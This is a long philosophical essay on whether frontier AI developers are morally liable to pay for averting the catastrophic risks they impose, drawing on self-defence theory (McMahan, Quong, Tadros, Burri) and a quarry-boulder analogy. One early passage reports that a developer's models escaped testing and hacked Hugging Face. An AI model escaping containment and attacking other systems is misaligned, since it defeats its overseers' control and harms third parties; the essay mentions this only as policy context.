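# The liability of AI developers to bear the costs of preventing the risks they impose

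## The argument and the ideas behind it

Many moral philosophers hold that whoever wrongfully endangers innocent people should bear the cost of averting the danger. The companies that train the most capable AI systems may be creating such dangers. If they are, people who want to reduce the risk from AI may be able to leave much of the cost to those companies, whereas a donor fighting malaria or drought has no obvious wrongdoer who should pay.

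Two invented cases show the contrast. In the first, a storm loosens a boulder on a slope above a village. Engineers estimate a one-in-ten chance that it will fall this winter. If it falls, it will kill 200 people, so the expected toll is 20 deaths. A $1 million steel barrier would stop it. Rescuers from the next valley, who have no family in the village and did nothing to cause the danger, must pay for the barrier or find somebody else who will.

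In the second case, a quarry company loosened an identical boulder, with identical odds. Its managers knew their blasting would loosen it and went ahead because a safer method cost more. The rescuers can demand that the company build the barrier, and if it refuses, they can ask a court or the regional government to force it. Suppose this costs them $50,000 in legal and engineering fees. The village ends up as safe as in the storm case, and the rescuers still have $950,000.

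### The developers and the risks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of the computing used (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's archive of AI legislation).

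The same law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on such a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The threshold of 50 people is far below what some researchers fear, which is that AI systems beyond human control could kill everyone.

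*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) takes a broader view, drawing on more than 100 experts. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks recommends solutions* lists the categories of risk as malicious use, malfunctions (including possible loss of control) and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. The quarry analogy fits malicious use and malfunctions much better than systemic risks. If thousands of employers adopt AI and wages fall, it is hard to identify which company caused the fall.

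The worry is already less abstract because one company's tests led to another company being hacked. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the activity or transaction that produces it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil gives an AI example in the podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (AXRP, 2024). If OpenAI sells a product that endangers someone other than the buyer or seller, the price does not reflect that danger, and neither party has a financial reason to worry about it. Weil proposes making whoever causes the harm pay for it. The developer would then weigh the full risk against the reward,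 much as a commuter weighs driving against walking. Weil also argues in Noema's *Your AI breaks it you buy it* that people feel freer to take risks when they do not bear the costs.

The argument concerns wrongful risk, meaning a chance of harm that one party imposes on others without adequate justification. Not every externality is wrongful. Every car trip puts pedestrians at some small risk, but few people think a careful driver wrongs them. The quarry managers clearly lack adequate justification, since they saved money at the village's expense. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution, and whose models also cure diseases, would be a harder case.

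### Liability, bystanders and cost-effectiveness

A person is morally liable to a cost when imposing it on her for a certain purpose would not wrong her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) contrasts this with harming someone as the lesser evil. In its trolley case, an engineer can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a side-track, where it will kill one workman. Turning the trolley may be permissible, but the workman keeps his right not to be killed, and many people think that whoever harms someone as the lesser evil owes compensation. An attacker whom the victim injures in self-defence, by contrast, has no complaint and no claim to compensation.

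The same difference applies to the boulders. If the rescuers in the storm case tear down a farmer's wall because they need the stone, they owe the farmer compensation, but they owe the quarry company nothing for making it buy the steel. The company is liable to pay for the barrier because the barrier protects against its boulder, and the villagers could not use that boulder to justify billing it for a new school. Philosophers disagree about whether blame, responsibility or mere causation makes a person liable, but the quarry company is clearly liable on any of these accounts.

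Legal liability means being answerable in law for harm, usually by paying damages. Much of it comes from tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone's negligent or dangerous activity has harmed them, as a Lawfare article on frontier AI explains. Moral and legal liability often coincide, but not always. In a country without working courts, the quarry company would be morally liable but face no legal consequences. An employer who did nothing wrong, meanwhile, may have to pay damages for what an employee did. The two also differ in timing, since courts mostly order payment after the boulder has fallen, whereas the barrier has to go up beforehand. Damages lower the risk in advance only if companies expect to pay them and take more care as a result, which is the effect on AI developers hoped for in the Lawfare article.

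The rescuers are bystanders, which here means third parties who neither create the threat nor have any special connection to its victims. A charitable foundation deciding whether to fund mosquito nets or work on AI policy is a bystander to both malaria and AI risk.

Such a foundation will want to know each option's cost-effectiveness, which is the harm it averts per unit of cost. In the storm case, the barrier averts 20 expected deaths for $1 million, or $50,000 per death averted. In the quarry case, the rescuers avert the same 20 deaths for $50,000, or $2,500 per death averted. The barrier still costs as much to build, but the figure is lower because "cost" now covers only what the rescuers spend.

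### The argument in steps

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Those who wrongfully impose a risk on others are morally liable to bear the cost of averting it.
2. Frontier AI developers wrongfully impose catastrophic risks on others.
3. Bystanders can cause the cost of averting those risks to fall on the developers, for instance through regulation, lawsuits, insurance or market pressure.
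4. So averting a given amount of AI risk costs bystanders less than averting an equal amount of natural harm.
5. So comparisons between work on AI risk and aid to people who suffer natural harm should shift in favour of the work on AI risk.

Most of the dispute about AI concerns step 2, and some of the evidence that seems to support this step supports only a weaker claim. In *Unmitigated* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, a panel of experts rated how much responsibility specialised AI developers bear for various risks. The average was 4.7 for weapons and cyberattacks, which the study labels "primary", and 4.1 for discrimination, labelled "high". The experts were judging who is responsible for a risk, and a developer can be responsible for a risk without imposing it wrongfully. Trout (2024) holds that developers alone should be legally liable, even without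 fault, for the AI disasters a proposed insurance scheme would cover, largely because they are the "least-cost avoiders", the parties able to prevent the harm most cheaply. This is a good economic reason to make developers pay, but it would apply equally to a developer who had done nothing wrong, so it cannot show that any developer has acted wrongly.

Step 3 is a practical claim, and the moral claim in step 1 does not establish it. If the quarry company has gone bankrupt or moved its money abroad, it is just as liable, but the rescuers still pay the million.

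Step 4 also relies on the word "equal". The two boulders need the same barrier, which works equally well on both. Nobody knows whether AI risk and malaria are alike in that way, and they very probably are not. Bed nets are a known technology with a known price. If the corresponding barrier for AI cost a thousand times as much per death averted, or if nobody yet knew how to build it, it would not be the better buy even if someone else paid nineteen-twentieths of the price. At most, steps 1 to 4 show that the comparison with aid needs a correction, and they leave its result open.

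### Two senses of "cheaper"

The claim that averting wrongful risk is cheaper can mean two things, which people easily confuse. It can mean that the bystander spends less of its own money, or that the cost matters less morally, no matter who pays it.

Leverage measures the saving in money, as the amount that a bystander causes others to spend on prevention for each dollar it spends itself. The rescuers at the quarry spend $50,000 on legal effort and the company spends $1 million on the barrier, so the rescuers' leverage is 20. Society as a whole saves nothing, because the barrier still uses $1 million of steel and labour. The legal effort adds $50,000, so the total is slightly higher than in the storm case.

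The liability discount is the reduced moral weight of a cost that falls on a person liable to bear it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy motivates it with a case called Ledge. A victim can save his life by pushing his attacker off a ledge, which will break the attacker's leg, or by jumping off himself, which will break his own arm. Most people think he may push, even though a broken leg is worse than a broken arm and a defender is supposed to choose the least harmful way of averting a threat. One influential explanation is that harm to the attacker counts for less because he is liable to it. Ledge does not establish the discount, however, because some philosophers explain the case without it, by appeal to what attackers have a duty to bear.

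Suppose that a dollar lost by the quarry company counts for half as much as a dollar lost by an innocent person. The half is arbitrary, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure the right fraction. The moral cost of the barrier is then $500,000, or $550,000 with the rescuers' fees, compared with $1 million in the storm case. The quarry barrier now does have a lower moral cost, and the reason doesn't depend on whose budget the rescuers are protecting. The calculation also depends on the company's losses falling on people who are themselves liable, but some may fall on customers or junior staff.

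Either advantage can occur without the other. If the rescuers in the storm case spend $50,000 persuading the regional government to build the barrier out of taxes, their leverage is again 20, but no wrongdoer has paid anything. This is awkward for step 4, because a malaria charity can lobby governments too. The step holds only if bystanders can shift more of the cost with AI than with natural harm, and the developers' liability is supposed to be the reason they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that some philosophers call a person liable to any cost she has a duty to bear, including taxes, even if she has done nothing wrong. In that sense, taxpayers with a duty to fund the rescue would be liable too, and the moral difference between the two boulder cases would be smaller.

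In the reverse case, forcing the quarry company to pay costs $2 million in litigation. The company's money may still count for less, but leverage has dropped to one half, so the rescuers would do better to buy the barrier themselves.

Steps 4 and 5 as written rely on leverage alone, since they concern what bystanders spend. That suits a donor with a fixed budget better than a government, which is accountable for the company's costs as well as its own. Leverage is also a poor thing to maximise. Rescuers who spent $50,000 to make the company build a $100 million barrier, no more effective than the first, would achieve a leverage of 2,000 but waste $99 million.

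### Why wrongful deaths need not count for more

In both boulder cases the same 200 people are in danger, and the comparison counts their deaths equally. The difference lies entirely in the costs, so the argument does not rest on a feeling that being killed by somebody is worse than being killed by something.

This is fortunate, because the feeling is a poor guide to whom to rescue. In *War and poverty*, Oberman (2017) imagines a choice between saving 100 people from an arson attack and saving 101 from a fire started by lightning. It seems clear that one should save the 101. Some philosophers conclude that the source of a threat is irrelevant to rescuers. Others use it only to break ties, so they would save 100 victims of arson before 100 victims of a lightning fire. The two views give nearly the same answer when thousands or millions of lives are at stake. A philosopher on the website AskPhilosophers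 similarly observes that premature death is much the same loss whether a murderer, an accident or a disease causes it, but that only the murderer might respond to a criminal law.

On one view, preventing a wrong is worth something in itself, so a rescuer may cause more harm to innocent people while saving the victims of an arsonist than while saving the victims of lightning. If so, there is an additional reason to put AI risk ahead of natural harm, separate from the saving in cost.

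### Where the parts come from

The idea of liability comes from the philosophy of self-defence, where Judith Jarvis Thomson (in 1991) and Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka (both in 1994) gave accounts that philosophers still debate. The idea that people take more care when they must pay for the harm they do comes from the economics of accidents. Comparing causes by harm averted per dollar comes from efforts to rank charities. No single published work appears to set out the whole argument.

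Oberman's article is perhaps the closest to this argument, but it reaches the opposite conclusion. He too compares defence against wrongdoers with cheap aid, and counts the lives each saves equally. But he argues that the possibility of relieving poverty can make an otherwise just war unjust, partly because war is such an expensive way to save lives. He cites an official estimate that the United States spent $444 billion on the war in Afghanistan between 2001 and 2009, and puts the cost of saving a life through the best anti-poverty programmes at $3,000 to $4,000. American taxpayers bore the expense of the war, however liable the enemy may have been. Oberman also doubts that poverty is a natural harm like lightning or storms, since violence, discrimination and misgovernment do much to cause it. If he is right, wrongdoers are also responsible for some of the harms that aid relieves, and a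 bystander might be able to charge them for the cost of relieving those harms.

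## Why someone who creates a threat can be made to pay to avert it

The first step of the argument needs an account of what makes people liable. Philosophers have mostly developed such accounts by thinking about killing in self-defence. Making a company pay is far less severe, but if a victim may kill an attacker because of something the attacker did, a government might be justified in charging a company for the same kind of reason. Which companies it may charge depends on what that reason is.

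### What liability adds to the lesser evil

Suppose a jealous man is trying to murder his rival, who can survive only by throwing a grenade at him. One person dies either way, so the rival cannot claim to be choosing the lesser evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a lesser-evil justification requires the good achieved to far outweigh the harm, because the person harmed, like the workman killed when a trolley is diverted onto his side-track, keeps his right not to be harmed. Some philosophers think the workman may claim compensation and even fight back, but the jealous man may do neither.

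In *Mortal Mistakes*, Christie (2022) borrows the philosopher Jonathan Quong's list of what follows when someone is liable. Harming her is much easier to justify, she may not defend herself against the harm, nobody owes her compensation for it, and third parties may help to impose it. Without this last permission, the rescuers from the next valley would not be allowed to intervene at the quarry.

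Liability also differs from desert. McMahan (2005) explains in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* that if someone deserves to suffer, there is a reason to make her suffer even when nobody gains by it, whereas liability gives no such reason. If the boulder rolled harmlessly into a ravine tomorrow, the quarry company would not be liable to pay for a barrier, though its managers might still deserve a fine if they had behaved badly.

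Philosophers often say that a liable person has forfeited a right. Tadros points out in *Causation, Culpability and Liability* that this only restates that she is liable. Explaining her liability requires showing how she lost the right, and the possible explanations differ on two well-known cases.

In Conscientious Driver, a woman keeps her car in good repair and always drives carefully. By bad luck, the car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save himself only by blowing it up with her inside. In the other case, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from the local prison. The murderer's identical twin, who knows nothing about the escape, breaks down nearby and rings her doorbell to ask to use a phone. She takes him for the murderer and aims her shotgun at him.

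Neither woman is to blame. Each acts permissibly given her evidence, but each is about to kill an innocent person, which would be wrong if she knew the facts.

### Four accounts of what makes a person liable

On the culpability account, which Kimberly Ferzan defends, only people who are to blame for a threat are liable, so neither the driver nor the homeowner is liable. This view is attractive because it gives people control over whether they lose their moral protection. *Defensive Liability* (Burri 2021) argues that someone who acts culpably chose an act she ought to have avoided, so she has no complaint if the cost falls on her. The homeowner is the hardest case for the account, because most people think the twin may shoot back. A defender can reply that the twin may give his own life extra weight even though the homeowner is not liable. But that permission belongs only to the victim and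 perhaps his family and friends, so it does not allow a stranger to intervene.

McMahan raises a different problem for basing liability on culpability. In one case, a villain pulls the trigger of a gun that his intended victim has secretly emptied, while a second gunman aims at the victim from behind a basement window. The victim can survive only by shooting the first villain so that his body blocks the window. McMahan thinks this would not wrong the first villain, although that villain poses no threat. But if a harmless attempt is enough to make someone liable, it is hard to explain why an attempt made last month, or having a murderous character, is not enough too.

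McMahan and Michael Otsuka make liability depend on responsibility for the threat, which a person can have without being to blame. She must be of sound mind, in control of what she does and able to foresee the danger. On this account both women are liable. The driver chose to drive for her own purposes, knowing there was a tiny chance she would kill someone. The account has trouble with a man who makes a phone call, unaware that a terrorist has wired his phone to a bomb. McMahan says he is not responsible. But a rigged phone is conceivable, just as a freak skid is, and the difference between them seems to be one of degree.

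Burri (2020), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, gives this account a better way to identify foreseeably risky activities. She counts an activity as foreseeably risky if people may do it only while observing duties of care. Drivers must train, stay sober and slow down in bad weather, but people making phone calls have no comparable duties. To be responsible for a harm, a person must also have caused it through a danger that those duties guard against, so a driver is not responsible if the sound of her engine gives a heart patient a fatal shock. Burri rejects a numerical threshold because the risk of an activity such as walking a gentle dog depends on which dogs and which walkers one counts. Blasting rock easily passes her test, and we can tell that it does without knowing the odds of a boulder falling.

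Quong's moral status account implies that the homeowner is liable but the driver is not. Careful driving benefits people so much overall that nobody has a right that others refrain from it, so the driver treats the pedestrian as having every right he has. The homeowner's shot could be permissible only if the man at her door had lost his right to life, and he has not. Quong thinks that whoever acts on the assumption that someone has lost a right should bear the cost if the assumption is false.

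Christie challenges this account with the case of Albert, who hates Betty and sends a runaway trolley down a side-track to kill her. The evidence, which he ignores, suggests that this will save five people on the main track, but those five were never in danger. On the evidence, his act was permissible as the lesser evil, and that justification does not assume that Betty lacks any rights. Quong's account therefore does not make Albert liable, which is very hard to accept. The account would also excuse a quarry company that endangered the village because it reasonably but wrongly believed its stone was needed for a dam that would save thousands.

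Judith Jarvis Thomson's account sets the weakest conditions for liability. Anyone who will kill a victim unless stopped, and has no right to do so, is liable, even if she has no control over it. That covers both women, and also someone whom the wind blows down a well onto a man trapped at the bottom. Thomson argues that the victim seems entitled to defend himself in all these cases, and that the simplest explanation is that each person will violate his right not to be killed unless she is stopped.

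McMahan replies that a falling boulder cannot violate a right, because morality places no constraints on boulders, and that the same is true of a person who is falling helplessly. One can answer that a person, unlike a boulder, has duties, and can fail in them without choosing to, as when someone forgets a lunch she promised to attend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case for Thomson's account, in which someone innocently blocks a victim's escape from a fire. Thomson denies that the victim may kill this person. But a malicious blocker would surely violate the victim's rights, and on Thomson's account malice makes no difference to whether someone violates a right, so the innocent blocker would violate them too.

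### Is it fair to charge people for their gambles?

McMahan and Otsuka defend the driver's liability on grounds of fairness. Since someone must suffer a terrible harm, it is fairer that the driver should, because she took a gamble she could have declined and the pedestrian took none. The idea comes from luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others because of bad luck, but not because of their own choices. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between two kinds of luck lets losses from avoidable gambles count as results of choice. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, because he could have kept his money in the bank, whereas a man hit by a falling meteorite has bad brute luck. McMahan adds that if the harm is indivisible, even a slight difference in responsibility can determine who should bear all of it.

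Seth Lazar objects that choosing to drive and then having bizarre bad luck is not enough to make someone lose her right to life. He also argues that the pedestrian, who could foresee that walking by a road might expose him to an out-of-control car, shares the responsibility. If so, perhaps the two should toss a coin to decide who survives.

Bazargan (2016), in *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, answers the point about shared responsibility by imagining the driver in a poor village where cars are rare. Villagers so outnumber cars that the driver is far more likely to hit somebody than any one villager is to be in an accident, and the villagers can hardly be said to gamble. Bazargan also scales the driver's liability to her slight responsibility, which makes her liable to some harm but not to death. Tadros reaches the same conclusion. Scaling liability in this way makes Lazar's first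 objection much weaker when the driver has to pay for steel rather than die.

Ferzan raises the related objection that the homeowner risks her own life if she doesn't shoot. Bazargan replies that risking one's own life is different from shifting the risk onto a man who may be innocent.

Burri attacks the fairness argument itself. She imagines a society in which everyone drives equally often and for the same reasons. When one driver skids towards a pedestrian, the two have made the same choices and differ only in luck. Holding people responsible for their choices also does not settle which costs belong to which choices. A society could announce that drivers will bear every cost of careful driving, or that whoever suffers such a loss will bear it. People could choose freely and knowingly under either rule, so choosing between the rules requires a reason other than responsibility.

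Burri concludes that responsibility supports the driver's liability only under five conditions:

- People have equal opportunities.
- The risk-taker could reasonably have avoided the gamble.
- Everyone knows in advance that risk-takers will bear the cost.
- Independent moral reasons favour that rule.
- People do not all impose similar risks on one another.

These conditions rarely hold together, which is why Burri leans towards culpability. A culpable attacker is liable in just and unjust societies alike.

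Burri's conditions protect drivers more than they protect quarry companies. Villagers do not impose a similar risk on a quarry's managers, and a legislature can announce in advance who will pay. Burri also mentions an independent reason for such a rule, which is much the same as Weil's economic reason for charging AI developers. Her worry about unequal opportunities concerns people such as a driver whose disability makes walking painful, and a profitable company is not much like that driver. But if the conditions hold, the case for charging a careful company rests partly on the benefits of the rule, and not only on the company's choice.

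In her later paper, Burri argues that liability has nothing to do with the fair distribution of harm. Suppose the pedestrian is 85 and has had a life full of opportunities, while the driver is 30 and has only just begun to escape a deprived childhood. Distributive justice might favour saving the driver, but liability does not seem to depend on how their lives have gone. If a stranger charges at a gardener with his fists raised, the stranger is liable even if the gardener has done worse things in the past.

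For Burri, a right against harm includes permission to enforce it, and anyone who is about to violate the right loses some of her own protection. The four accounts therefore differ in how well they protect victims and how much control they give people over losing their own protection. Thomson's protects victims most, but it lets people lose their protection through no choice of their own. The culpability account gives people the most control but protects victims least. Burri thinks control matters a great deal, and she suggests that people become liable when they act impermissibly by their own beliefs or evidence and their act then threatens unjustified harm. On this view the driver and the homeowner are not liable, but someone who obeys an order at gunpoint to kill an innocent person is, because he can tell that the act is wrong even though he may be blameless.

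Burri admits that her proposal has an ugly result. If soldiers who reasonably believe their government's lies are about to shell a village of civilians, and peacekeepers can stop them only by killing them, the peacekeepers would have to stand aside. She also does not claim that her change of frame refutes the responsibility account. Its defenders can say that people violate a right whenever the harm comes from a choice they made as responsible agents.

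### From force to money

People who act permissibly, and are blameless, can still have to pay for what they do. In Bazargan's example, a hiker who is bleeding badly after an accident breaks into an empty cabin to bandage his wounds and call for help. He is right to do so, but he clearly owes the owner money for the broken window and the medical supplies he used.

One could reply that defensive force requires fault while compensation does not, because physically harming people is harder to justify than making them pay. Bazargan rejects this reply because having to pay can also lead to physical harm. For example, a man who must pay for the surgery of a stranger he injured may be unable to afford surgery he needs himself. Even if the reply were sound, it would not obviously help a careful quarry company, which would only have to pay.

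Bazargan describes his position as a moral counterpart to strict liability, the legal rule that people must pay for harm caused by certain dangerous activities even if they were careful. His examples include transporting volatile materials and keeping venomous snakes. Anglo-American law does not apply this rule to careful driving, and he suspects this is because driving benefits nearly everyone, including pedestrians.

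The hiker's debt is for damage already done. In *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros uses the idea of an enforceable duty to connect such debts with the cost of prevention. Applied to the quarry company, his general argument runs as follows.

1. The company has an enforceable duty to build the barrier, even though building it will set the company back, and an official has the standing to enforce that duty. Under some conditions, she does not wrong the company by forcing it to build.
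2. So the company is liable to that compulsion.
3. In forcing it to build, the official harms the company but does not wrong it.
4. So the company is liable to that harm.

The phrase "under some conditions" allows for requirements such as asking the company first. Tadros supports the argument by comparing prevention with compensation. When a court official makes someone pay for an injury he caused, the payment leaves him worse off but does not wrong him. Tadros thinks the same is true of prevention, because the duties to stop a harm one has set in motion and to compensate for it afterwards are both closely tied to the duty not to cause it.

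Quong thinks liability to pay damages may have a very different basis from liability to be harmed to avert a threat. Tadros replies that it would be surprising if such closely related duties rested on very different considerations.

The cabin case gives Quong some support, since the hiker owes compensation for a break-in that the owner had no right to prevent. But Bazargan can reply that the break-in is permissible even on the full facts, whereas killing the pedestrian or crushing a village is not, so the same objection does not apply to preventing them. Tadros's argument applies more directly to making people pay than to killing them. A government that makes a company build a barrier is forcing it to do its duty, while the victim of an ordinary attack does not force the attacker to do anything. Tadros believes he can extend the argument to such attacks, but the boulder case does not depend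 on that extension.

If enforceable duties create liability, innocent people can be liable, such as taxpayers with a duty to fund the barrier. In *Duty and Liability*, Tadros describes a passer-by who can save a drowning child but would lose a finger doing so. If he refuses, someone else is permitted to push him in to save the child.

Tadros's main case in the paper mentioned earlier shows how such duties compare. Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man, ordering him to kill Dan. Wilma's letter gets lost, and the hit man acts on Veronica's. Irene, an innocent person, is standing nearby. Dan may force Irene to help him if the burden on her is small, although he may have to try to persuade her first and compensate her later if he can. If Wilma could help instead, he should choose her over Irene, and he should choose Veronica over Wilma. Fault and causation each add to what a person owes.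 On this view, the rescuers in the boulder cases can be liable too, but the company owes far more and should pay before they do.

Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, argues that duties and liabilities correlate because the same moral reasons often produce both, not because duties generate liabilities. As an example of a duty without a matching liability, he imagines royal guards who promise to sacrifice themselves for the king whenever they can, but state that nobody else may sacrifice them. A boulder rolls towards the king. Any guard who can divert it into the guardroom has an enforceable duty to do so, but if no guard can reach it, a third party may not send it there.

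This does little to help a solvent company, which can do its duty and knows what enforcement would involve. Another pair of Oliver's cases is a bigger problem for the idea that a careful company must pay. In one, a factory worker has pulled the first of two levers that open a floodgate when she learns that a man is trapped in the discharge pipe. She must accept serious injury, perhaps even death, rather than pull the second. In the other, a single lever starts a ten-minute countdown, and she learns about the man just after pulling it. She can press an emergency stop, but doing so would badly injure her. Oliver thinks she may refuse, because her duty is now more like a stranger's duty to rescue.

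If he is right, a company that blamelessly loosened a boulder owes the village roughly what rescuers would owe if a storm had loosened it. Tadros has the opposite intuition. He imagines that a tornado has blown a man down a well, where he will crush someone at the bottom. Tadros thinks the man must steer himself away even if it means losing a leg, while a bystander might have to give up only a finger to prevent the death. This is because people get the main benefit of their own bodies and should bear more of the burdens that come from them. The same reasoning seems to apply at least as well to a company that keeps the profits from its blasting.

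### Failing to stop a threat

Once its engineers find the loose boulder, even a blameless company must decide whether to prevent the harm. In *Material contribution, responsibility, and liability*, the philosopher Christian Barry distinguishes the most a person has a duty to bear to prevent a harm (the required cost) from what prevention would actually take (the necessary cost). If someone could avoid bruising your finger only by losing a leg, the necessary cost exceeds the required cost, and he is not responsible for the threat to your finger. But he is responsible if he fails to save your leg when doing so would only bruise his finger.

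Barry applies this to a man called Abel, who is picnicking on a hill when a runaway cart heads for a woman below. Abel did not set the cart rolling, but he can stop it by pressing a button that raises a fence. He cannot be bothered, and soon the button is useless and saving her will place a much greater burden on someone. Barry argues that Abel is now liable to bear more than he originally owed, because his refusal is the reason anyone faces the greater burden.

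Cécile Fabre defends a similar view, as do Barry and Gerhard Øverland. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates them with Sally, who refuses to rescue a drowning man because she does not want to get her shoes wet. He can save himself by knocking her into the river, where piranhas will eat one of her fingers. Sally had no duty to give up a finger to rescue him, but on these views her refusal makes her liable to lose one. Adil Haque disagrees and limits her liability to the burden she had a duty to bear in rescuing him. Helen Frowe denies that bystanders can be liable at all.

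Suppose the company loosened the boulder without fault and found out in September, when a $100,000 net would have held it. The company refused to buy one, and by December only the $1 million barrier can stop the boulder. If the company was required to bear a cost of $100,000, Barry's reasoning would make it liable for the full million. Haque's limit would cap its liability at the cost it originally had a duty to bear. The refusal also provides a basis for liability under the culpability account, since the company is now to blame for leaving the villagers in danger.

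Barry's view also covers natural harm. A rich landowner who could have stopped the storm's boulder for a trivial sum but refused might also be liable for the cost of the barrier. Burri also thinks that people can become liable by violating a right to aid. This narrows the difference between the two boulder cases, although a company that created the danger still has to bear more at the outset than a landowner who did not.

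### Which accounts require fault

The table compares the two women with a quarry company that observed every duty of care but loosened the boulder. The final column extends each account from defensive harm to the cost of a barrier, an extension that not all of these philosophers would accept.

| Account | Conscientious Driver | Homeowner | Careful quarry company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | Not liable | Not liable | Pays only if it becomes culpable, for instance by ignoring the boulder |
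| Wrong by one's own beliefs or evidence (Burri) | Not liable | Not liable | Pays only if it acts wrongly by its beliefs or evidence |
| Moral status (Quong) | Not liable | Liable | Does not pay if careful blasting is a justified practice, as careful driving is |
| Moral responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | Liable | Liable | Pays |
| Scaled responsibility (Bazargan) | Liable, but not to death | Liable to more than the driver, but not to death | Pays up to a limit set by its responsibility |
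| Enforceable duty (Tadros) | Liable, but not to death | Presumably liable to some degree | Pays, though less than a culpable company might have to |
| Causation (Thomson) | Liable | Liable | Pays |

Only the culpability account requires the person who creates a threat to be blameworthy. Burri's alternative requires wrongdoing that the person could recognise, which someone under duress can commit without being blameworthy. Quong's account requires neither blame nor recognisable wrongdoing, but it does not make careful people liable for risks that are part of a justified practice.

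The car will hit the pedestrian unless he stops it, but the boulder has a one-in-ten chance of falling this winter. If it was never going to fall, there was no actual threat, so neither Thomson's nor McMahan's account applies, and the company would have paid for a barrier that nobody needed. An enforceable duty to take precautions fits this case better, because people must take precautions before they know whether the harm will happen.

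## How much cost may be imposed, and by whom

A liable person is liable to only a limited amount of harm. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Angela is about to slap Victoria for spilling tomato juice on her carpet, and Victoria can stop her only with a flamethrower. Victoria has to put up with the slap, although Angela is entirely in the wrong. Similarly, the quarry company's liability for a $1 million barrier does not entitle the rescuers to bankrupt it, or to ignore what happens to its staff.

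### Costs to the liable and costs to everyone else

McMahan distinguishes two limits on the harm a defender may cause. Suppose Andy attacks Victor, who can defend himself only with a grenade that will also injure Billy, an innocent passer-by. Narrow proportionality limits the harm Victor may do to Andy, who is liable to some harm but not an unlimited amount. Wide proportionality limits the harm Victor may do to Billy, who is not liable to any, so Victor may injure him only for the sake of a much greater good.

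The narrow limit is much higher than the wide one. Most people would let Victor hurt Andy more than Andy threatens to hurt Victor, and would let the victim of a murderous gang kill several of its members. At the quarry, the narrow limit applies to the company's $1 million. If a court also halts the blasting and 40 truck drivers lose their jobs, the wide limit applies to the drivers' losses.

*Justifying Harm* (Rodin 2011) shows that a person can be liable to a harm even when inflicting it is not the lesser evil. If a would-be murderer is a surgeon on whom five other lives depend, he is just as liable to be killed, but killing him is not the lesser evil. Likewise, if the quarry supplies stone for a new hospital, its owners are liable to pay just as much, but the patients' loss still counts against closing it. The same would be true of an AI developer whose models help to find new medicines.

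Sometimes imposing a loss on one person needs a combined justification, based partly on liability and partly on lesser evil. Suppose the quarry company was fairly careful and is therefore liable for only $600,000 of the barrier's cost. The rescuers might justify making it pay the other $400,000 as the lesser evil, since 20 expected deaths are far worse than losing that sum. But the company could claim the $400,000 back afterwards, presumably from the villagers or the taxpayers, which makes that part more like a forced loan.

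The odds of harm may also affect the limit. Rodin imagines a faulty watering system that threatens to do $100 of damage to a neighbour's carpet. If the damage is certain, the neighbour may do $100 of damage to the system to stop it, but if the chance is only 10 percent, he may not do as much. Threats to life seem different. If an attacker forces someone to play Russian roulette, the victim may kill the attacker, even if only one of the gun's ten chambers is loaded. Rodin thinks this is because a court can later compensate the neighbour for a ruined carpet but cannot compensate someone who has been killed.

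The boulder has the same one-in-ten odds as the gun, so on this view the company's liability does not shrink to a tenth. Rodin thinks this can hold even when the probability is barely above zero, which is hard to accept for costs as large as that of a barrier. A company whose blasting had a one-in-a-billion chance of killing one person would surely not be liable for $1 million.

### Does blame raise the limit?

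McMahan, Bazargan and Rodin think that a culpable person is liable to bear more cost than someone with an excuse. According to Rodin, McMahan holds that a defender may have to use less force, or accept more risk, against an attacker who is partly excused.

Quong disagrees, and thinks the limit depends on the importance of the right under threat. In one of his cases, Dave decides to mug somebody and has no excuse, while Eric is about to commit an identical mugging under mild pressure from others. Quong finds it implausible that Dave's victim may use more force than Eric's. He thinks the same about two men who threaten identical assaults in a bar, one sober and the other mildly drunk because friends spiked his drinks.

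Christie argues that Quong has no good grounds for dismissing culpability. Quong's examples also involve very mild excuses, so any difference in liability would be small and easy to miss. A better test would compare a malicious attacker with one who is barely to blame.

Even without culpability, the limit on cost may depend on the kind of wrong. Suppose one hiker carelessly sends rocks towards a woman below, while another carelessly mistakes a woman for an attacker and pushes her in front of a boulder to shield her supposed victim from it. Both women face the same injury, but if using a person as a shield is a more serious wrong than endangering her by accident, the second hiker is liable to bear more cost. The quarry company is like the first hiker, since it gains nothing from the villagers being in the boulder's path.

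For a $1 million barrier and 20 expected deaths, these disagreements hardly matter, because the cost is probably below the limit on any of these views. They would matter a lot if averting a risk meant giving up most of a company's business. On Quong's view, two companies liable for the same danger have the same limit, however badly one of them behaved. On McMahan's, the better-behaved company has a lower limit, and somebody else has to pay the rest.

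### The discount and the Ledge case

Imposing a proportionate harm can still be wrong if a less harmful defence would work. But necessity cannot simply mean doing the least harm, because in the Ledge case the victim may break his attacker's leg rather than his own arm. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) proposes that defenders minimise morally weighted harm, where harm to an attacker counts for less than the same harm to a victim or bystander.

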